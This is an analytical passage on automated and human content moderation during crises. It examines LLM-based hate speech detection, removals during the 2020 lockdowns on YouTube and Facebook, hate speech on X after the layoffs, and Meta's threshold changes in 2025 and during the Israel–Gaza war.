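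GPT-4 classifies a tweet such as "Another maskhole who thought he was beyond getting the virus" by answering a series of questions, with each answer added to the input for later ones. It first checks whether the text mentions a target, which can be a named individual or an identity such as age, nationality or being an anti-masker. It then looks for derogatory words, ignoring casual swearing, and checks whether they are aimed at the target. Without this check, a complaint about a stupid camera at Chinese New Year would look suspicious, even though "stupid" describes the camera. Finally, GPT-4 assesses whether the words incite hatred against the target and gives a verdict. It did not flag a tweet saying that nobody wanted teenagers around anyway, because it classed the remark as belittling but not as an incitement to hate.

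For comparison, the researchers used two smaller, traditional classifiers and retrained them every quarter on the previous quarter's labelled tweets. The table gives recall for all three events combined.

| Recall | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateGuard | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| BERT-base, retrained | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Tweet-NLP, retrained | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

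HateGuard performed best in every quarter, with a precision of 0.94 or 0.95. For the two retrained classifiers, training on one quarter's labelled tweets, fewer than a thousand, doubled the recall of one and more than tripled that of the other. So retraining can work with far fewer than 20,000 labels, but here the labels arrived a quarter late. In the first three months of 2021, which include the attack on the Capitol, the two classifiers caught 31% and 16% of the hate connected with it. They caught more than 80% in the next quarter, long after the peak.

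HateGuard's scores probably overstate its performance. The annotators used a code book with almost the same questions as GPT-4's prompt, including the same unusual identities, so GPT-4 in effect had the labeling criteria, which the competing models lacked. The researchers also took the early examples from the first month of each quarter and tested HateGuard on the later months, so the Capitol attack test left out January, when hashtag use peaked.

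It is also unclear how much the new terms contributed. With a generic prompt from earlier research, GPT-4 already had a recall of 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the category. HateGuard's prompt mainly raised precision, from 0.69–0.82 to 0.92–0.96. The two prompts differ in both the step-by-step questions and the list of new targets and insults, so either could be responsible. GPT-4 also came out after all three events and may have learned words like "maskhole" in training.

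The high precision would also drop on a real platform. HateGuard's results imply that it flagged about 4% of the harmless tweets. If its error rates stayed the same and 1% of posts were hateful, about four in five of its flags would be wrong. That share would probably be lower in practice, because ordinary posts are easier to classify than tweets from a political fight, but a score of 0.94 on this test is still weak evidence that the system could remove posts on its own.

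### What people still have to do

HateGuard can't start until a moderator has noticed a new wave of hate and picked out examples of it. Statistical drift detection might detect the change sooner, but a person would still have to recognise which of the new posts are hateful. That requires reviewers who know the language and follow the news, and a platform may be short of them during a crisis.

HateGuard then expands its list using the posts it flags. In a trial on mask-related hate, it found one target and two insults in the first ten tweets and had 39 entries by the end of the buildup. Vishwamitra and colleagues report that these largely matched their own manual analysis. But nobody had to approve each entry, so a wrongly flagged post could add an innocent word to the prompt and make similar mistakes more likely. The words that Franzese and colleagues collected are an obvious risk. If the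 prompt lists "karen" as an insult, the system still has to recognize when the word is just someone's name. Vishwamitra and colleagues warn against using the system without supervision.

Changes to written instructions can also have side effects. Willats and colleagues tested a product sold by their employer, Contextual AI, in which a language model looks up the relevant part of a hate speech policy before judging a post. They added Trump voters, furries and homeless people to the policy's list of protected groups, and without retraining, the system scored an F1 of 0.97 on attacks against them. When they then removed homeless people from the list, the system correctly stopped flagging attacks on that group, but the share of attacks on Trump voters that it caught also fell from 94% to 85%, although that part of the policy had not changed. In a crisis, a platform would want to rerun its old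 tests after every edit, which takes much less time than retraining but still adds work.

### Whether newer language models have the same problem

In *Hatevolution* (2025), Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues tested 20 language models and moderation tools on changing language. In one experiment, on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, most models' F1 scores fell over time on hateful posts and rose on harmless ones. The F1 score of GPT-4o, the best of them, fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on hateful posts. The researchers suspect that models rely on words' older associations and miss newer ones, such as the use of "gammon", a kind of ham, as a political insult.

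The published scores suggest a more mundane explanation, which is that the share of hateful posts fell. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, apparently called every post harmless. For a model that does this, the F1 on harmless posts is $2n/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the share of posts that are harmless. Its scores of 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022 therefore imply that about half the posts were hateful in the first year and about 29% in the last. A drop like that lowers the F1 on hateful posts even if the classifier hasn't changed.

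A model's recall and false positive rate can be calculated from its two F1 scores and the base rates. The paper's example of the decline is mT0-large, whose F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38. Its recall was 49% and its false positive rate 44% in both years. GPT-4o's recall also stayed the same, at 81%, while its false positive rate rose from 31% to 36%. For at least these two models, the change in the base rate explains most or all of the apparent ageing. Little ageing was to be expected anyway, because most of the models with a known training cutoff had training data from after most of the test posts.

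The other experiment is more convincing. It used 341 pairs of sentences, in which the second sentence replaces one word of the first with a new expression from 2020 to 2023 that means the same thing, such as "doomscrolling" or "long covid". A model should give both sentences the same verdict. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9%. Perspective changed its verdict in only 3% and also had the best overall score, so a large general model isn't necessarily steadier. Blended words such as "maskhole" caused the most changes.

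Di Bonaventura and colleagues also conclude that good results on standard hate speech tests don't predict good results on changing language. Their correlations are mostly negative or near zero, but with 20 models the margins of error are wide and all include zero, so the data can't settle whether the conclusion is right.

Some evidence suggests that broader training helps. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a language model trained on 36 datasets of harmful content handled tasks held back from its training better than classifiers built for a single task. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct update on HateGuard, and tests more recent models on a benchmark covering the same six topics. The table shows F1 out of 100 for some of these models.

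| Model | Anti-Asian | Ukraine war | Age | Vaccines | Masks | Capitol | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86 | 82 | 52 | 55 | 39 | 58 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82 | 72 | 41 | 35 | 30 | 27 | 59 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 66 | 68 | 42 | 31 | 12 | 24 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67 | 65 | 50 | 60 | 58 | 55 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, updated | 84 | 78 | 69 | 73 | 70 | 74 | 77 |

Claude Opus 4.6 does well where the targets are nationalities or ethnic groups and badly where they are opponents of masks or supporters of Trump. This looks like a disagreement about who can be a victim of hate speech rather than unfamiliarity, since the training data of a model from 2026 surely mentioned anti-maskers. Zhang and colleagues themselves define hate speech as an attack on people for inherent characteristics such as race or religion, which do not include refusing to wear a mask. The low scores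 on age fit this explanation less well, since age is an inherent characteristic. How a prompt describes hate probably matters a great deal too. With the generic prompt in the HateGuard study, GPT-4's precision and recall on mask-related hate give an F1 of 77.

The last row of the table shows a third way to update a classifier, between retraining on thousands of human labels and editing a prompt. Zhang and colleagues had language models write posts about the six topics in the voices of different invented people, had other models label them, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on just 540 of the labeled posts. Its overall F1 rose from 61 to 77. Two much smaller classifiers improved by 7 and 12 points. Small classifiers are cheaper to run because they are far faster than large language models. In the same study, one trained on a larger set of such posts classified 520 posts a second on a single processor,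 96 times as many as Claude Opus 4.6. A platform could use a prompted language model in the first days of a crisis and later move most posts to a small retrained classifier.

None of these studies measures how well a language model moderates posts about an event that happened after its training data ended. The 540 examples share this weakness because the models that wrote them came out after the pandemic and the Capitol attack, and could draw on years of text about both. In the first week of a new crisis, the models' training data would not cover the targets or the insults, so someone would have to supply them.

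## Losing human reviewers: the 2020 lockdowns and later staff cuts

The pandemic emptied the offices where reviewers would have learned to recognise the new words it produced, such as "chinavirus" and "maskhole". In March 2020, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter warned that they would make more mistakes while software took over some of the reviewers' work (Michigan Public, 2020). Reviewers decide cases and label the examples that classifiers learn from, so the platforms lost some human decisions and some training labels.

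### Why reviewers could not simply work from home

By early March, Facebook was telling its own employees in many countries to work from home, but most of its reviewers worked for outside contractors and had to keep coming in. One of them told The Intercept (2020) that nobody on a team of more than 20 had permission to stay at home to avoid infection. A Facebook spokesperson said some reviewing had to happen in the office for "safety, privacy and legal reasons".

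Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said on a March 18 press call that the biggest problem with reviewers working from home was mental health, according to a transcript published by Facebook (2020). People who spend long hours on posts about suicide need support, and the offices provided it, along with resilience training and compulsory breaks. Facebook didn't employ the reviewers directly and doubted it could ensure they got the same support at home. Some review queues also contained users' private data, and Facebook had to negotiate new working arrangements with each contracting firm before anything could change.

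Images of child sexual abuse are harder to review from home. In Infosecurity Magazine's *89% Reduction in Removal of Child Sexual Abuse Webpages During #COVID19* (2020), Jake Moore of the security company ESET explained that investigators have to view such images under strict conditions with colleagues present, partly to protect the victims. Viewing them at home would break the guidelines.

Facebook therefore moved its most sensitive review queues, including those for suicide, child exploitation and terrorism, to full-time employees. It also assigned more people to suicide and self-injury content, because Zuckerberg feared that isolation would make depression more common. He expected moderation of less urgent categories to suffer.

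Much of the problem was temporary. On a second call on May 12, transcribed by Facebook (2020), Zuckerberg said that a majority of the contract reviewers were now working from home and that some others had voluntarily returned to the office. So for a lot of ordinary material, the obstacle was contracts and safeguards that took about two months to sort out. Other work stayed in the office. In November, Michigan Public (2020) covered an open letter from Facebook moderators, whose employer replied that their work could not be done from home because of its nature.

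On Tuesday, March 17, the same week the reviewers left, Facebook's anti-spam system began blocking links to genuine news about the coronavirus, including stories about school closures. According to the Associated Press's *Facebook bug wrongly deleted authentic coronavirus news* (2020), Facebook restored all the wrongly deleted posts later that day. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, blamed a bug and said it had nothing to do with changes in the moderator workforce.

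Nobody outside the company could check this, but it is plausible. The system also deleted posts on other subjects, which fits a general fault better than a classifier confused by pandemic news. Software can fail during a crisis for unrelated reasons, and it is easy to blame the failure on a staff shortage that happens at the same time.

### YouTube lets the software decide

A platform with too few reviewers can limit enforcement to what people can still check, which leaves up more content that breaks the rules, or it can let software remove videos that nobody has checked, which takes down more videos that are allowed. YouTube considered both options and chose to let software remove videos without human review.

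This was a bigger change than it may sound, because YouTube had built its classifiers to work with reviewers. Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* explains that the company deliberately configured its systems to pick out content that *may* violate its policies. A reviewer can clear a false alarm in a few minutes, but if the system removes whatever it flags, someone loses a video. On the normal day in the invented example above, 4,950 of 12,950 flags were wrong. Reviewers would have cleared those posts, but without reviewers the platform would delete them, even with the same classifier and threshold.

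YouTube knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 in the first quarter of 2020 to 921,000 in the second, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The videos wrongly removed for child safety included dares and other clips that were posted innocently but might endanger minors.

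Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) reported that total removals rose from 6.1 million to 11.4 million. That is an increase of 87%, though YouTube described it as "more than double". TheWrap gives 5.6 million for the first quarter. If that figure is right, removals slightly more than doubled, although TheWrap's article says "nearly twice".

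YouTube also tried to limit the damage to people who posted videos. It mostly withheld strikes for removals that no person had reviewed, with exceptions when it was very confident that the video broke the rules, and it assigned extra resources to appeals. Twitter promised not to permanently suspend any account based on automation alone. Facebook was less cautious. In May Zuckerberg said it was relying more on automated systems to disable accounts as well as remove posts, at a time when many users had no way to appeal.

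One benefit of automatic removal is speed. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views and only 24% had more than ten. Such early removal is good when a video breaks the rules, but not when a harmless video disappears before anyone can watch it.

### Why half of appeals succeeding doesn't mean half of removals were wrong

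Appeals roughly doubled, and so did the share that succeeded.

| YouTube, 2020 | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,500 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

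The 50% covers only the 2.9% of removals that someone appealed, and people who think YouTube made a mistake are more likely to appeal than people who know they broke a rule, so it isn't the error rate for all removals. The 1.4% in the last row is closer to a minimum error rate, because it leaves out everyone who lost a harmless video and didn't appeal.

How far the true rate lies from 50% depends on how differently the two groups behave. Let $e$ be the share of removals that were mistakes, $w$ the share of wrongly removed videos whose owners appeal, and $v$ the same share for correctly removed videos. If YouTube decides every appeal correctly, the share of appeals that succeed is

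$$s = \frac{ew}{ew + (1-e)v}$$

which can be rearranged as

$$\frac{e}{1-e} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{v}{w}$$

Suppose owners of wrongly removed videos are ten times as likely to appeal as owners of correctly removed ones. With $s$ at 50%, the right-hand side is one tenth, so about 9% of removals were mistakes, or roughly a million videos. With $s$ at 25%, as in the first quarter, the right-hand side is one thirtieth, so about 3% were mistakes, or 200,000 videos. The factor of ten is a guess, and a smaller factor would give higher error rates in both quarters.

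The comparison between the quarters is more reliable than either estimate. If the factor is the same in both quarters, the odds that a removal was a mistake triple when $s$ rises from 25% to 50%, whatever the factor's value. The factor may have changed, since YouTube was withholding strikes and people had less reason to appeal. But it would have to change a lot to cancel a tripling, so YouTube's removals almost certainly became less accurate.

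There is another reason that YouTube probably removed far more videos by mistake than the 161,000 it reinstated. Reviewers normally clear millions of flagged videos each quarter. YouTube didn't say how many such videos it removed in the spring of 2020, but even a modest fraction of those millions would exceed 161,000.

Whether YouTube made the right choice depends on how many of the additional 5.3 million removed videos broke the rules, and how harmful those were. YouTube published neither figure. In September 2020 Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. According to YouGov's summary of that report, Mohan said software lacks the human ability to understand context and nuance, but is still useful for removing "the most obvious offenders".

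### Why Facebook's results went in both directions

Facebook's figures for the same months don't show a general rise in removals. Most of the numbers below come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020). They are counts of "actions", which include removing a post, covering it with a warning screen and disabling an account.

| Actions, 2020 | January–March | April–June |
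|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1 million | 479,400 |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million |
| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million |
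| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million |

Facebook's actions on suicide and self-injury posts fell even though the company had tried to protect this work by moving it to full-time staff and adding people. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, explains that Facebook relies heavily on people to judge such posts, and that their decisions also help its technology remove identical and near-identical copies. So when a reviewer is missing, the platform also loses the automatic removals that their decisions would have led to. Rosen adds that the remaining staff dealt with the most harmful posts first, so the harm may have grown less than the fall in actions suggests.

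The hate speech total rose instead because Facebook had been automating more of that moderation. It had recently expanded its automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved detection in English, and made further improvements in the second quarter, including in Burmese. The share of these posts that its software found before any user reported them rose from 88.8% to 94.5%. Together with the totals, these percentages imply that software accounted for almost all of the increase, with the posts it found first rising from 8.5 million to 21.3 million and those first reported by users rising from about 1.1 million to 1.2 million.

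According to Rosen, the number would have risen even without the lockdown. But Facebook had said it was relying more on automatic removal while reviewers were away, which may have contributed to the rise. The published numbers don't show how much of the rise, if any, came from this change.

Actions against child exploitation rose on Facebook but halved on Instagram, perhaps because Instagram's systems were less developed. Rosen said on the May call that the company had built some of its detection tools for Facebook first and only later applied them to Instagram.

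When a reporter asked in March how far Facebook could rely on AI, Zuckerberg said people could see where Facebook was likely to miss more by looking at the share of removed content that the company found before users did. His own example was terrorism, at 98% or 99%, and the prediction held there. It failed badly for Instagram, where software was finding about 90% of the suicide and self-injury posts that were taken down, but actions on them fell by 79%. Actions on hate speech quadrupled on Instagram, even though software was finding only 45% of what was removed. The measure shows only whether the company or a user found a post first, so it is a poor guide to whether software can work without reviewers.

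Not every fall in the table is due to missing reviewers. On Facebook, actions on suicide and self-injury had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and reviewers were away for only about the last two weeks of that quarter. Such counts often fluctuate. Rosen said in May that a few viral memes can push a number up in one quarter, and that it falls again when people stop sharing them. The Instagram figures are better evidence of the effect of missing reviewers, because actions there had risen to 1.3 million just before the collapse.

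### What Facebook stopped measuring

When Facebook ran short of reviewers, it cut back on appeals first. Zuckerberg said in May that the company was prioritizing initial reviews of severe reports over appeals about less severe content. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020), appeals then fell to almost nothing in every category. Users could still register disagreement, but Facebook told them it probably wouldn't review the content again. Rosen says the company did look at many of these complaints and restored some posts.

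This makes Facebook's 22.5 million actions on hate speech hard to judge. YouTube's appeals showed that its accuracy had dropped, but not by how much. Facebook had no comparable figure, so many of its hate speech actions could have been mistakes without anyone outside the company knowing.

The one clue is that in the second quarter Facebook restored, without any appeal, 533,000 posts in its terrorism category and about 135,000 in its organised hate category. The terrorism restorations equal about 6% of the quarter's actions in that category. Some of the restored posts may date from an earlier quarter, but Facebook evidently found a large batch of its own mistakes, though it is unlikely to have found them all.

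Facebook also stopped drawing and labelling the random samples it uses to estimate prevalence, so that the people who did this could work on removing harmful posts. As a result, it published no prevalence figures for violent and graphic content or for adult nudity in the second quarter. Actions on violent and graphic content fell by 41% that quarter. People may have posted less of it, or Facebook may have missed more, and a prevalence estimate could have shown which.

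Facebook estimated that posts that broke its suicide and self-injury rules made up less than 0.05% of views. This was only an upper limit, which Facebook uses when a sample contains few or no violating posts. If the true share had doubled from 0.01% to 0.02%, the published figure would have been the same.

This decision meant that Facebook lost the means to check its results just as it was changing how it enforced its rules. The choice was understandable, because in the first weeks of an emergency an hour spent removing posts about suicide seems more valuable than an hour spent labelling a random sample. Rosen expected to have prevalence figures again for the third quarter, and promised an outside audit of the company's numbers starting in 2021.

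Classifiers also depend on reviewers over the long term. Zuckerberg told reporters that Facebook wouldn't miss much more terrorist content in the near term, but that over the long term "the training of the AI system degrades". The events of 2020 didn't really test this, because most of Facebook's contract reviewers were working again within two months and YouTube was bringing back more of its reviewers by September.

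### Abuse pages that stayed online

The clearest evidence of what happens when human reviewers are missing comes from outside the platforms. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity whose analysts look for web pages showing child sexual abuse and report them for removal. The number of these pages taken down fell from 14,947 in the four weeks before March 16, 2020, to 1,498 between March 16 and April 15, according to BBC's *Coronavirus*. The second period was a few days longer, so the daily rate fell by about 91%.

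Susie Hargreaves, the charity's chief executive, said that the analysts who find the material were working as normal, but that pages stayed up for longer after they reported them. The charity blamed a shortage of staff at technology companies, hotlines and the police. A report may have to pass through several of these organisations before anyone deletes the page, so a delay at any of them keeps the page up for longer.

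This count comes closer to isolating the effect of staffing than the company figures do, because the rules didn't change, no new classifier arrived and the charity doing the counting had no reason to flatter the platforms. But it covers only one month, and it doesn't show how many of the pages came down later or how many people saw them in the meantime. Much of this material is also on ordinary web servers rather than on social media. In 2019, the Netherlands alone hosted 71% of what the charity found. The 91% therefore describes a slowdown in one kind of removal that depends heavily on people, and removals on a platform with good automatic matching would probably have slowed much less.

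### Hate speech on X after the layoffs

Reviewers were away for months in 2020, but Twitter's later staff cuts lasted longer. After Elon Musk bought the company, now called X, on October 27, 2022, most of its workers resigned or lost their jobs, including many who worked on trust and safety.

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, measured hate speech in English from January 2022 to June 2023. They collected posts containing slurs from a fixed list during five random five-minute periods a day. They then used Perspective, the Google tool that did so poorly on new insults, to remove posts that were very sexual or scored below 0.7 for toxicity. Perspective suits this task better because the list already contains the words. The researchers read random samples of 100 posts and found that 44 were clearly harmful before filtering and 91 after. Most of the rest quoted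 a slur to condemn it, came from people who had reclaimed the word, or were pornographic.

They estimated an average of 2,179 hateful posts a week before the purchase and 3,246 after it, an increase of about 50%. A comparison sample of posts containing common words such as "thing" grew by only 8%, so hateful posts became about 38% more common relative to this sample. These counts cover only overt slurs, and the researchers note that they exclude the coded language many extremists prefer.

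Total likes on hateful posts also rose by 70%. The researchers report a smaller increase for ordinary posts, but they give it as 4% in one place and 24% in another, and their weekly totals of 64.0 million and 84.6 million imply 32%. Likes on hateful posts did rise more, but the gap may be much smaller than the 70% and 4% figures suggest.

Hickey and colleagues say their data can't show that the layoffs caused the increase in hate speech. The increase began just before Musk bought the company, when the old staff were still there. Musk had promised looser moderation, and some users may have acted on that promise early. A US midterm election followed shortly after the purchase. The company also reinstated influential accounts it had suspended for promoting hate, and some users left for Mastodon, Threads and Bluesky, which may have changed who was still posting.

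A shortage of reviewers also wouldn't obviously explain why one kind of slur increased so much more than the others. Weekly posts with transphobic slurs rose from 115 to 418, while those with racist slurs rose by 42% and those with homophobic slurs by about a third. In April 2023, X deleted its protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy, and in the same month a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman led to a boycott and a wave of abuse. The researchers left out the worst week in each category, which removes the peak of that wave but not the weeks around it.

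The study does establish that the increase lasted. Earlier research had covered only the weeks around the purchase, when a lasting increase would have looked the same as a short burst of slurs from people testing the new owner. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert counts the longer period among the paper's strengths. Having fewer reviewers may have helped keep hate speech high after other factors had raised it. To find out, researchers would need to know how many reviewers X had each month, which posts they removed and how quickly. X hasn't given them that information, and it cut off their access to its data during the study.

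### Meta raises its thresholds in 2025

Meta's enforcement changes of January 2025, which were close to the opposite of YouTube's in 2020, are a useful comparison because Meta made them without announcing a cut in reviewers at the same time. It limited its proactive searches mainly to illegal content and serious violations, and relied more on user reports for lesser ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before removing a post.

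Meta had decided it was removing too much content. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

That figure counts mistakes, which a company can reduce by removing less content, so it doesn't necessarily show a large gain in accuracy. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) makes the converse point that a company acting on more content with the same precision makes more mistakes. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argued that the improvement came partly from looking for fewer violations.

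Precision figures allow a rough check. Unlike YouTube's appeals, they don't depend on anyone complaining, because Meta takes a sample of everything it has acted on and has people label it again. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The estimate for December 2024 corresponds to a precision of 80–90%.

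If precision rose from 85% to 90%, mistakes per removal would fall by a third. For total mistakes to fall by 75%, removals would then have to fall by more than 60%. This is only an illustration, because the 75% is for the United States and the precision figures are global. But it suggests that SMEX is right and that most of the reduction came from removing less. Meta reported fewer actions across a range of policy areas and gave the changes as part of the reason.

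Removing less content isn't a failure if little harm follows, and Meta says that prevalence stayed about the same in most categories. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The main exception is violent and graphic content, whose prevalence on Facebook roughly tripled in a year and a half. Meta gave a different explanation for almost every step of the increase.

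| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | rose again | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and workflows for reviewers, which affected labels |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
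| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The second and third rows of explanations matter most here. In two consecutive quarters, Meta acknowledged that its efforts to make fewer mistakes had let people see more violent content. A higher threshold should produce this tradeoff, and it happened without a lockdown or a mass layoff. The later figures are harder to interpret because new training may have led reviewers to label more posts as violating. If so, part of the jump to 0.19–0.20% may reflect the change in labeling rather than an increase in violent content. However, the earlier figures may have been too low.

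Anyone who blames missing reviewers for a rise in harmful content therefore has to rule out a change of this kind. At X, such changes came at about the same time as the layoffs. On Facebook in 2025, such changes alone raised the prevalence of violent content.

### Replacing reviewers in 2026

Meta has since begun to cut human reviewers, saying in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside contractors as it introduced newer AI systems, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). The company chose when to make these cuts, whereas in 2020 it had to manage with the software it had when the reviewers left. Its language models are also much better at judging posts than the classifiers of 2020.

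Some employees say the change has gone badly. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they told the Guardian in November they were working in "skeleton teams", some with two-thirds or half of their former staff. They said the AI systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and wrongly remove posts. Users then find it harder than before to get someone to correct the mistake. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

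Meta replied by citing the tests in which its models made fewer mistakes on average than people. Both accounts could be true, because a system can do better on average and still do worse in a language with few users. Employees who deal with complaints are a good source on how hard it has become to correct an error, but they see only the mistakes, so they are a poor source on the overall error rate.

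Meta's published figures don't show a general decline. Global precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, slightly better than in the third quarter of 2025. But the employees spoke five months after June, and a global average could hide a decline in the smaller languages they were worried about.

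## Lowering removal thresholds during the Israel–Gaza war

In October 2023, Meta lowered its removal thresholds because it feared leaving up too many harmful posts, whereas in 2025 it raised them to remove fewer harmless ones. On October 7, 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel in which the attackers killed an estimated 1,200 people and took about 240 hostage. Israel's military campaign in response had killed more than 18,000 people in Gaza by mid-December. Violent footage surged on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta was unsure whether it had enough reviewers to check it.

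### What Meta changed in October 2023

Meta immediately classed the attack as terrorism under its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals. It would now remove praise or support for the attack, footage made by the attackers, and images showing victims at the moment of attack. Meta also declared the highest crisis level under its Crisis Policy Protocol and set up a team that worked around the clock, according to its human rights report for 2023 (Meta, 2024).

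According to the Oversight Board, Meta also lowered the confidence thresholds its classifiers used to remove violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment. The change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages.

Meta also used matching banks to remove copies of videos that specialist staff had judged to break the rules. It withheld strikes for these removals, because someone who shared several clips of the war could otherwise have lost their account. It also withheld strikes for some other graphic content, to avoid punishing people who were trying to draw attention to the war.

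Meta also lowered the score at which it stopped recommending a borderline post to people who didn't follow the account. But it relaxed some spam limits on frequent posting, because someone who posts every few minutes during a war may well be a witness.

In the nine days after the attack, Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic. Meta gave this figure to US Senator Elizabeth Warren, whose office quoted it in a follow-up letter (Office of Elizabeth Warren, 2024). The figure combines deleted posts with posts that stayed up behind a warning screen, and Meta didn't split it by language. It also doesn't show how many of these items Meta would have acted on at its usual thresholds.

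### Hiding comments at 25% certainty

The Board published no percentages for the removal thresholds. The known figures are for a milder measure, hiding hostile comments on Instagram, and come from the Wall Street Journal investigation *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023). Instagram normally hid a comment when its systems classified it as rule-breaking with at least 80% certainty. After the attack, comments increased five- to tenfold in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, according to Ynetnews' summary of the investigation, *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. Meta halved the threshold across the region. When hostile comments kept appearing from the Palestinian territories, it lowered the threshold again there only.

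| Certainty needed to hide a comment | Usual | First cut | Second cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Palestinian territories | 80% | 40% | 25% |

The list of countries comes from Shtaya's *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (2023). The Intercept (2023) and a December 2023 letter from the Office of Elizabeth Warren repeat the Journal's percentages, so neither is independent confirmation. Meta confirmed to the BBC that it had toughened moderation of Palestinian comments in response to a "spike in hateful content", but the BBC's article, *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*, gives no percentages.

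In the Palestinian territories, Instagram now hid comments that scored between 25% and 40%. If the scores were accurate probabilities, 60% to 75% of those comments were harmless. By Elkan's rule, a 25% threshold makes sense only if missing a hostile comment is three times as bad as hiding a harmless one.

A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold there to match its results elsewhere. There is some logic in this, since the same threshold leaves more hostile comments visible where they are more common. But the lower threshold treated commenters unequally, because Instagram was now more likely to hide a harmless comment from Ramallah than the same comment from Beirut. An engineer at Meta warned in internal messages that the change could be "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian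 users", the BBC reported.

The explanation also depends on the software being able to understand the comments. Schechner and colleagues reported that Meta's tools struggled with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic. A classifier that handles a dialect poorly will miss hostile comments and misjudge harmless ones, and lowering its threshold helps only with the hostile comments it missed. The Intercept found that Instagram had hidden a comment containing only three Palestinian flag emoji. According to Shtaya, Meta said it hid the emoji only in contexts that were offensive under its rules. It isn't clear whether the lower threshold caused Instagram to hide that comment.

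### The Al-Shifa Hospital video

In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. People, including children, lay on the ground injured or lifeless, and one child appeared to be dead from a head injury. The caption, in Arabic and English, blamed the "usurping occupation", meaning the Israeli army, and tagged news and human rights organisations.

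According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*, Meta's systems removed the video under the policy on violent and graphic content, which banned videos of people with visible internal organs outside a medical setting. The user appealed, but Meta's systems rejected the appeal because the classifier gave the video a high score. No person reviewed the video at either stage.

Meta removed the video based on a classifier's score, then used a classifier's score to decide the appeal. If the classifier had misclassified the video, nothing in this process would have caught the mistake.

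The user then appealed to the Oversight Board. After the Board selected the case, Meta said it couldn't determine whether the video showed internal organs. It also accepted that even if they were visible, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen, because the user had shared it to raise awareness. Meta restored the post with a warning screen and added the video to a matching bank so that identical videos would stay up with the same screen. Meta's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023) calls the removal an error.

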